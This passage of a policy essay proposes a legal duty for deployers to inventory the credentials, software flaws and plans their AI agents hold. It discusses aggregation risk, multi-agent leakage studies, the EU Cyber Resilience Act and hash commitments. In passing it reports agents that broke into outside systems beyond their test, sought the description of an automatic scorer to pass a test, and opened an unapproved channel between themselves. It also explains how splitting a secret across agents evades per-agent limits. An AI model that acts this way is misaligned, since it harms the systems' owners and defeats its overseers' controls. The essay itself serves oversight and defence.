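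One reply is that the executive order already requires that the official be able to identify or describe the damage, and that the compilation reveal something new. Officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to, or in order to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. People with authorised access can challenge a classification before an impartial official or panel, and the order protects them from retribution.

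These limits help less than they seem to. The public can't use the challenge procedure, which is for people who already hold the information, and the order says its rule on doubt creates no right to go to court. Another reply is that mosaic reasoning can also restrain governments. The appeals court made its remark in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), which held that tracking a suspect's car by GPS for weeks revealed far more than any single journey.

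A nervous assessor could abuse an inventory in the same way, by putting every note in the high band because it might combine with something. The definition of V allows a stricter rule. Anyone who claims that an item matters in combination should name the other items, show that the agent can reach them, and state which goal they serve together. The diagram and the flaw pass this test easily, but a supplier's preference for calls before noon probably doesn't.

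### The Conversational Risk Accumulation framework

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, July 2026) proposes a way to score accumulated information automatically. It uses the term Conversational Risk Accumulation for cases where each message in a conversation looks harmless but the whole conversation doesn't. Its framework combines three signals: how far the conversation has drifted from its original topic, how much the model has disclosed, and whether the model is refusing less often.

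The disclosure signal is the closest to an inventory. It lists the people, organisations and places that the model has mentioned, with the kinds of facts disclosed about each. For an organisation, these can include internal system names, credentials and customer lists, so the framework covers strategic information as well as personal data. Each fact adds 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. The framework multiplies each organisation's total by the square of the share of its listed facts that the model has disclosed. It then adds the results for everyone and everything on the list and divides the sum by the highest possible total.

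Suppose the pump maker is the only name on the list, its system names and customer list are confidential, and its credentials are restricted. Disclosing only the system names scores about 0.03, and disclosing only the credentials scores about 0.05. Disclosing both scores about 0.33, around four times the sum of the separate scores, so the framework does allow for combination.

But it does so only within a single person or organisation. If the portal runs on another firm's software, the framework might list the flaw under that firm and the network diagram under the pump maker. It would then add the two and miss the combination that raised V to 0.45. The squared share can also overstate a combination. If the list had separate places for a key and a flaw that open the same database, disclosing both would raise the score sharply, although the second adds almost nothing.

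Mishra and colleagues tested the framework on 1,200 artificial conversations, half risky and half harmless but on similar topics. They measured how often a risky conversation scored higher than a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. A simple weighted sum of the three signals achieved 0.598 overall. On "aggregation leakage", where harmless disclosures add up to a sensitive one, it achieved only 0.159, so it usually ranked the harmless conversation as riskier.

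Mishra and colleagues attribute this failure to the disclosure signal. The harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained many names and places, which raised their scores. Their other results suggest that the topic-drift signal contributed more to the failure, because the aggregation score rose to 0.678 without topic drift and fell to zero without disclosure. Whichever signal was more responsible, adding the signals with fixed weights performed worse than using only some of them.

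A small neural network trained on the signals and a few other features scored 0.993 overall, with a perfect score on aggregation. When the researchers trained it without aggregation cases, it got every one of them the wrong way round. GPT-4o-mini, reading each whole conversation, made no mistakes. This suggests that an assessor should examine related items together before scoring them, though artificial conversations built from templates are an easy test. The experiments also didn't check whether the four tier weights match the power that facts give. Mishra and colleagues describe the weights as adjustable reference values and the scores as relative indicators, and they only sketch how the framework might apply to agents that use tools.

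### Copies

A second copy of the flaw in the same agent's memory adds almost nothing to V, since the agent can already do everything the flaw allows. It mainly makes deletion harder, because V stays the same if the company removes one file and overlooks the other. An inventory should therefore count the fact once but list every location.

A copy in another agent's store can add much more than a duplicate in the same store. Suppose the pump maker's purchasing agent can only send e-mail, and the flaw adds 0.02 to its V. A second copy in that store adds nothing. A maintenance agent can run code on the company network, and for that agent the flaw is worth 0.10 on its own. If the maintenance agent already holds the network diagram, receiving the flaw raises its V by 0.38, from 0.07 to 0.45.

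Agents often pass such copies on as part of ordinary work. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with agents arranged in several ways, such as a coordinator with workers or a group of equals. No agent was hacked or given malicious instructions. As the researchers added agents, the rate at which protected information reached the newcomers rose from 0% to as much as 52.2%, while the overall rate of leakage barely changed. The rate starts at 0% by definition, because the smallest arrangement had no added agents. The 52.2% is still high, although the choice of software for connecting the agents made an even larger difference.

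Copies can be hard to recognise, because agents tend to retell a fact in their own words. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that checks whether each recipient is allowed to have a protected value. It cut unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%, and 95.5% of the remaining cases happened because the filter didn't recognise the value. An inventory that tries to match copies across stores would have the same difficulty.

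### Counting by file, by fact and by group

There are at least three ways to count what several agents hold. Counting by file adds the single-item weight of every file. Counting by distinct fact merges the copies in each agent's store and weighs that agent's facts together. Counting by group pools the facts and tools of all the agents that can share information, and then calculates V for the group as if it were one agent. If every agent has the same tools, the invented figures come out like this:

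| Arrangement | By file | By distinct fact | By group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent holds the diagram and the flaw | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The same agent holds ten copies of the diagram and one of the flaw | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One agent holds the diagram, another the flaw, and they can exchange messages | 0.02 and 0.10 | 0.02 and 0.10 | 0.40 |
| The same two agents have no way to share | 0.02 and 0.10 | 0.02 and 0.10 | 0.02 and 0.10 |

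Suppose a company limits each agent to a total weight of 0.20. Under the file count, an operator whose backup program made ten copies of a diagram would break the limit, while an operator who kept one copy of each item would not, even though both agents can do the same things. Counting each distinct fact once fixes this. But an operator could evade the limit under either count by giving the diagram to one agent and the flaw to another, and only the group count would still total 0.40.

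Experiments confirm that splitting information among agents doesn't make it safe. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested 119 scenarios in which several agents each held a table that was harmless by itself, such as a list of customer numbers and names or a list of purchases. Another agent questioned them to try to work out something private, such as a customer's worry about his heart. When the agents holding the tables relied on ordinary step-by-step reasoning to protect them, the questioner succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases. That figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result, because the questioner had a correct plan of questions from the start. The private facts were mostly personal, and no equally direct test appears to exist for plans or software flaws.

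In Patil and colleagues' tests of defences, agents that pooled their records did better on harmless tasks than agents that reasoned separately, and still blocked most sensitive questions. When each agent reasoned separately about what the questioner might be after, the agents blocked 89% to 97% of sensitive questions, but their success on harmless tasks fell to 53% to 62%. When they pooled their records of past questions and any one of them could refuse, they blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive questions and succeeded on 66% to 70% of harmless tasks. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls disclosure by combination the outcome that step-by-step controls address least.

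A determined operator could even split a single fact between two agents. To hide the bid of 985, the operator picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 412, and stores it with one agent. The other agent gets the bid minus that number, 573 (adding 1,000 if the result is negative). Neither number alone reveals anything about the bid, because each is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 999 whatever the bid is, but together they add up to 985. A scanner would find no bid in either store, and each number alone has a weight of zero. The group count includes the bid only if the assessor weighs the two numbers together.

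Limits on individual agents fail for related reasons. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies a chain of agents in which each agent's output is allowed to reveal only a set number of bits about its own private data. The paper finds that the chain as a whole can still leak considerably more, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones pass on.

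When counting by group, it is hard to decide where a group ends. A group limited to agents with an approved channel between them leaves out agents connected in other ways, such as through the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in July. An operator can also carry notes between two agents that have no channel, so agents that one operator runs for the same purpose should normally count as a group. But if any possible route counts, nearly every agent in a company that uses e-mail belongs to one large group, and the count is of little use for assessing any one of them.

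The mosaic problem also arises when agents can work together, and a similar approach helps. The pump maker could report what each agent could do alone and what it could do with the agents it can reach, and name the channel that connects them. If the maintenance agent scores 0.07 alone and 0.45 with the purchasing agent, the company can see that blocking messages between the two would remove most of the danger until somebody patches the portal.

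## How could a law require the inventory without exposing its contents?

A holdings inventory would show an attacker which items an agent has, where they are and which matter most. At the pump maker, the most dangerous entry would be the one that lists the network diagram and the portal flaw together, because it would point an intruder to a route that might otherwise take weeks to find. The US government already treats such lists as sensitive. The National Archives' CUI Registry, the official list of sensitive but unclassified categories, has an entry on the Department of Homeland Security's computer systems that gives "systems inventories and enterprise architecture models" as examples.

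The agent itself might also read the inventory. An agent that had gone wrong could use it to find a key it had saved months earlier and lost track of. The deployer should therefore store the inventory where none of its agents can read it, which takes some care if an AI classifier helps compile the inventory.

A law requiring the inventory could let more people read it. If every deployer had to send its full inventory to a regulator, one break-in there would expose them all. The EU has faced a similar problem with software flaws, and its solution is the best available test case.

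### The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It applies in full from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a vulnerability is actively exploited if reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. ENISA runs the online platform that receives the reports.

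The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Each report goes to a national computer-security response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*.

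The pump maker's new pump would probably fall under the Act, because customers can adjust its speed remotely. Its control program has a check that fails when a field is empty. According to Mondaq, the existence of a vulnerability doesn't trigger the duty to report, so the company has nothing to report as long as nobody exploits the flaw. If an intruder used it to change a customer's pump speeds, the 24 hours would start once a first assessment made the exploitation sufficiently certain. In either case, it wouldn't matter whether an AI agent had read about the flaw.

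The CRA thus counts attacks on products but not what anyone knows. It also requires the manufacturer of the attacked product to report, so OpenAI would not have had to report the flaw its agent used in the Medicare portal, even if the portal had been in Europe. It is unclear whether an agent whose operator meant no harm would count as a "malicious actor".

### The experts' letter and the safeguards

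While the EU was still negotiating the Act, 56 experts from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab, joined by the digital-rights group EFF, wrote an open letter against the reporting duty. The letter, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that dozens of government agencies would gain a real-time database of unpatched flaws. Governments might use the flaws for spying, criminals might steal them, and manufacturers might become less willing to hear from researchers if each finding triggered official notices.

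The experts wanted the EU to drop the duty or change it in four ways. They asked it to ban the use of reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and to require reports only after a fix was public. They also asked it to exempt good-faith research and to have the Act build on the international standard for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The final Act kept the 24-hour deadline. The experts largely got their exemption, because the Act's definition requires a malicious actor and so leaves out flaws that only good-faith researchers have exploited. The other safeguards mostly control who sees a report and when. Article 16, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lets the first national team delay passing a report on in exceptional circumstances, particularly when the manufacturer asks. Under supplementary rules of 2026 (text on Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law), that team must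 stop sharing through the platform if an intruder has compromised it. These safeguards do not include the ban on intelligence use.

The experts argued in their 2023 letter that a skilled person who knows a flaw exists can often reconstruct it. Attackers can now turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days and sometimes within minutes, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), and AI models can do part of that work. A one-line hint in a stolen report is therefore probably more useful to an attacker now than it was then.

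The CRA handles part of this problem well by requiring reports of actively exploited flaws. At least one attacker already knows about each of these flaws, so keeping it from the response teams mainly helps that attacker. That reasoning would not apply to an inventory of an agent's holdings, because many of the flaws in it would be unknown to any attacker. A law that pooled them in one place would create a danger that the CRA largely avoids.

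### The reporting platform's first months

ENISA opened the platform on the day the duty began. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a private guide to the Act, the agency had published the address only the day before. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that companies have to type each notification into a web form because the platform has no connection for automatic filing. ENISA has postponed voluntary reporting, including of near misses, without giving a date.

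One minor early problem was that the platform set the 72-hour deadline at 48 hours after the early warning, so a company that had warned promptly could see its report marked overdue too soon. If the platform is down, ENISA tells manufacturers to file later, though they may contact their national team directly in the meantime. The agency had upgraded the software to version 1.3 by 4 November, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

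None of this shows whether the safeguards work. ENISA has not published a count of notifications, and its first report on trends isn't due until September 2028. In November 2026, details of two flaws called PHP2Shell became known before the security updates came out, according to media reports cited in Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026). The law firm does not explain how the details got out, so the case is not evidence against the platform.

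### Descriptions and totals

The simplest way to avoid a central store of secrets is to leave the inventory with the deployer. The GDPR does this with the Article 30 record, which the company keeps and shows to the authority on request. A law on agents could go further and give different readers different versions of each entry:

| Version | Reader | Entry for the flaw in the supplier portal |
|---|---|---|
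| Full | The deployer's security staff | Portal runs scripts uploaded in place of invoices; copy in the agent's memory file |
| Description | Inspector | Unpatched flaw in own server; lets the holder run commands; one agent; high band |
| Total | Regulator | One of four items in the high band |

The CRA already uses something like the middle version. In "particularly exceptional circumstances", ENISA at first receives only general information about the product and the nature of the exploit, and the national team holds the rest. General descriptions protect large companies better than small ones. A thief who learned that a bank had an unpatched flaw in one server would still have to search thousands of servers, but the pump maker may have only one that outsiders can reach.

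Totals reveal the least, although a change in a total can still reveal something. If the pump maker's high band went from four items to five in the week after a security test, a reader could guess that the test had found something. Reporting totals quarterly would make that guess harder. The regulator could compare two companies' totals only if both used the same goals and the same rule for the bands.

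### Cryptographic commitments

A regulator that sees only totals needs assurance that the deployer won't rewrite the entries behind them. A cryptographic commitment can provide it. The deployer puts an entry through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and files the fingerprint with the regulator. If the regulator later asks for the entry, it can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the one on file. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint under a good hash function, so the deployer can't substitute a different entry.

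A plain fingerprint would not protect a short secret. Someone who knew that the pump maker's bid was between €900,000 and €1.1 million, in whole thousands, could compute the fingerprints of all 201 possible entries in well under a second and see which one matched. The deployer therefore adds a long random number r, which it keeps secret, to the entry m before applying the hash function H:

c = H(r, m).

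If r has 128 random bits, the thief would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values for each possible bid.

The deployer can file one fingerprint instead of thousands. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one remains. For 10,000 entries, this takes 14 rounds. To prove what a single entry contained, the deployer reveals that entry, its random number and 14 other fingerprints. The remaining 9,999 entries stay hidden.

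A commitment doesn't show that an entry was true or that the list was complete. A deployer can commit to a false entry, and a key it never listed has no fingerprint to check.

### Anthropic's ledger of flaws

Anthropic has used commitments on a large scale for flaws that its models find in open-source software. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic withheld most details of the flaws it had found because over 99% were still unpatched. It now keeps a public ledger with a hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report.

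The ledger reveals each finding in stages. Before Anthropic reports a finding to the people who maintain the program, the entry shows only the hash and a date. After the report, it also shows the finding's status, severity and discovery date. The program's name and the type of bug appear only when the time allowed for a private repair runs out. Readers can then check the published details against the hash.

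As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 |

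About 12% of the reported flaws therefore have a patch. On 22 May, Anthropic (2026) had counted 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. The patched share has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws not known to be patched has roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The comparison is rough because the November figures also cover other Claude models. Some of the 4,458 may not be real flaws, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without outside review. The full text behind the ledger would still be extremely useful to an intruder, so a law should not require such a list in readable form.

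Developers can repair flaws much faster when they have enough staff. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

Under the ledger's rules, if Anthropic withdraws a commitment, its hash and date stay on the list. Otherwise, a company could commit to several contradictory versions of an entry, reveal the convenient one and quietly remove the rest.

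The ledger's dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first posted the hash. If a law required such a record, the regulator's receipt should set the date. The ledger is also voluntary and much shorter than the list of candidates. Many of the missing candidates may be false alarms or still awaiting review, but outsiders can't tell from the hashes which real flaws are missing.

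### Inspection on site

Only someone who looks at the agent's stores can check whether an inventory is complete. An inspector could do this at the deployer's premises and take away only the result. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has rules for this kind of inspection. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and inspectors may choose at random which rooms to enter. These rules are largely untested, because no government asked for a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

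Random sampling would work well for checking the inventory's entries but badly for finding omissions. If 5% of the entries were wrong, an inspector who opened 59 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But if a memory of 10,000 notes contained 50 strategic ones, a random sample of 59 notes would usually include none of them.

Planting items is a better test for omissions. The inspector could put 20 invented keys and flaws where the agent will come across them, wait a week, and identify the ones the agent saved. If the agent saved all 20 and the inventory listed 17 of them, the deployer's process found 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 97%. This estimate applies to real items only if they are about as easy to find as planted ones and the deployer's staff don't know which items the inspector planted.

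### Trade secrets shown to a regulator

A trade secret generally keeps its legal protection when a company shows it to an official who has to keep it confidential, because trade secret law has never required that only one person know the secret. The danger is what the authority may do with the information afterwards.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that disclosing data submitted while the statute promised confidentiality could be a taking of the company's property, for which the government would owe compensation. Data submitted without that promise had no such protection. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that commercial information is confidential under the Freedom of Information Act at least where its owner keeps it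 private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

The EU's trade-secrets directive doesn't stop other laws from requiring companies to give information to authorities, or from allowing authorities to publish it. A law that requires an inventory should therefore itself require authorities to keep the entries confidential and exempt them from public-access requests. The law still can't undo a leak, which is another reason to let inspectors read the entries on site and file only totals.

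### Existing AI laws

The EU's AI Act requires logs but not inventories. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must be able to record events automatically, and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months once the rules take effect. The logs should help people notice risks and monitor how the system works. The pump maker's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include buying castings.

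For systems the rules cover, a detailed log could help someone reconstruct what an agent had read, but the Act doesn't require anyone to do that. A log entry such as "file opened, 14:02" also doesn't show whether the file contained a key. A log that recorded the full text would also contain the key, adding another location to the inventory.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's similar law will allow 72 hours. California's incidents include injuries from loss of control over a model, and models that deceive their developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. None of these incidents depends on which keys, flaws or plans an agent has collected.

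California's redaction rule would suit an inventory, however. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents it has to publish, but it must describe the nature of each redaction as far as it safely can, justify it, and keep the full text for five years. An inspector can then compare the description with the full text.

### A draft duty

No existing law appears to require a deployer to list what its agents hold. One that did could have these elements:

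| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anyone running an agent that can execute code or log in to other people's systems, including in tests |
| Categories | Working credentials and unpatched flaws, plus any other non-public item in the high band |
| Unit of count | The distinct fact, with every location, for each group of agents that can share |
| Event that triggers an entry | An agent saves the item beyond the task, or uses it |
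| Threshold for filing totals | At least one high-band item that belongs to somebody else |
| Deletion | After the owner has repaired the flaw or replaced the credential |
| Audit | Yearly inspection on site, with planted items |
| Notification | To the owner, within 72 hours of confirming the item |
| Security research | No filing while the test stays within systems whose owners have agreed |

The scope depends on which tools an agent has, so there would be no equivalent of the Omnibus IV exemption for companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. It has to include a company's own tests, because neither of the 2026 incidents involved a product released to customers. It would cover the pump maker's maintenance agent, which runs code, but not a purchasing agent that can only read files and send e-mail. Excluding fraud by e-mail leaves a real gap, but far fewer deployers would have to comply.

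The categories are based on evidence that flaws and credentials give the most power to agents that can run code. Drawings and bid prices would seldom need an entry, so most trade secrets would also stay out of the inventory. The high-band rule is meant to cover items like the description of the automatic scorer that OpenAI's agents sought in July. The rule would cover them only if the assessor had listed "pass the test" as a goal.

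An inventory that counts identifiers can count the same flaw twice. On Anthropic's dashboard, one finding in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP has two public vulnerability numbers. A finding can also have both such a number and a GitHub advisory, so the 733 identifiers in Anthropic's figures don't correspond to 733 flaws. The law should count what a holder can do, and treat two numbers for one flaw as one entry.

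Deciding when the clock should start is harder. The CRA starts it when the manufacturer becomes aware of exploitation. According to Mondaq, a support ticket that arrives outside business hours and goes unnoticed doesn't start it. For agents, an awareness rule would reward deployers for not looking. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only through a later review of its own records. The draft instead starts the clock when the agent saves or uses the item. Nobody can list an item they haven't noticed, so the law would also have to require regular scans, perhaps weekly, and treat an item as late only if a reasonable scan would have found it.

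A numerical threshold, such as a rise of 0.05 in V, would be hard to enforce because measuring V precisely takes many test runs. Whether an agent holds somebody else's key or flaw is usually a yes-or-no question.

Notifying owners would probably do the most good, because an owner who replaces a key or patches a flaw makes every copy of that information useless, including copies nobody has found. Companies rarely share such information by choice. EU organisations that provide essential or important services score 26.30 out of 100 on sharing security information with peers, according to Help Net Security.

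The word "confirming" in the draft matters because it limits how many reports maintainers receive. By Anthropic's figures, they would have received almost 38,000 if the clock started when a model first suspected a flaw. They actually received 5,087, and have patched only 629 of those. A flaw that an agent has used on a real system needs no further confirmation. The law also needs a route for reaching owners who are hard to contact, since OpenAI's message about the Medicare portal went to an inbox for public tip-offs. Austria's new cybersecurity law offers a model. It lets the national response team act as intermediary when a finder has no suitable contact, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners.

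Deletion comes last because stolen items can be evidence, like the stored credentials that linked OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

The research exemption needs a firm limit for a similar reason. The experts of 2023 had good reason to protect researchers who look for flaws in order to fix them. But the July intrusion began during a test of how well models exploit flaws, so an exemption for all security research would have covered the worst known case. Under the draft, the exemption would have ended when the agents reached a system whose owner had not agreed to the test.

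### Cost and gaming

The EU is reducing record-keeping, and a new inventory would add to it. If a classifier flags 850 of an agent's 10,000 notes, as in the earlier example, and a person spends one minute on each, the first review would take about 14 hours for one agent. The draft would require less time, because software finds most credentials by their form, and later scans would cover only new notes. But a company with hundreds of agents would still need staff for the work.

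A better version of the objection is that those people could be patching flaws instead. Help Net Security reports that 45% of the IT service providers in an ENISA survey took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Patching a flaw removes the danger posed by everyone who knows about it, which listing it doesn't do. A company that is three months behind on its patches should probably hire someone to install them before hiring anyone to write an inventory. The exception is a flaw or key that belongs to somebody else, because the deployer can't repair it and the owner may not know about it.

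Deployers could also game the count by using a weak scanner, rating items too low, or moving an agent to a subsidiary. Planted test items would expose a weak scanner, and an inspector could re-rate a sample of entries. Counting agents that share an operator and purpose as a group would catch some transfers to subsidiaries, but not two cooperating companies that share information outside approved channels. Financial regulators have never fully solved the same problem with hidden accounts, so some evasion is likely to remain.

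### Deletion that nobody can verify

A deployer can prove that it once had a file, but not that no copy remains. Destroying the key to an encrypted file makes that copy unreadable but doesn't show whether another exists elsewhere. Even an honest deployer may be wrong about whether the information is gone, since some facts still appeared in ChatGPT's answers after the auditors had deleted its memories.

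This matters less for credentials and flaws, because the owner can cancel a key or install a patch without trusting the deployer to delete anything. Nobody can cancel a drawing or a recipe, so for those a law can only require the deployer to sign a statement that it has deleted them, with a penalty if a copy turns up later.

### Limits on access and tools

A rival proposal would restrict what agents can reach and do instead of counting the information they hold. A deployer could give the purchasing agent one folder rather than the whole drive, use passwords that expire within the hour, and block the agent from running code. These limits have a large advantage over an inventory because they work on items nobody has identified. In the invented figures, leaving an agent with only e-mail would cut the portal flaw's weight from 0.10 to 0.02, even if the company did not know about the flaw.

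Limiting an agent's access also doesn't create a list of secrets that someone could steal. The company can choose the purchasing folder based on what the agent's task requires, without knowing what else is on the drive.

Limits make an agent less useful, and a permitted folder can still contain a stray password such as "kestrel". Limits can also fail without anyone noticing, as OpenAI's did in July, but a scan of the agents' stores can reveal the failure.

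The case for limits first is strong, especially for ordinary companies. The draft duty already encourages limits because it binds only deployers whose agents can run code or log in to other people's systems. The pump maker could keep its purchasing agent outside the duty by restricting it to e-mail and one folder. The maintenance agent can't do its job without running code, so the company would have to scan that agent's stores and list the keys and flaws it finds there.
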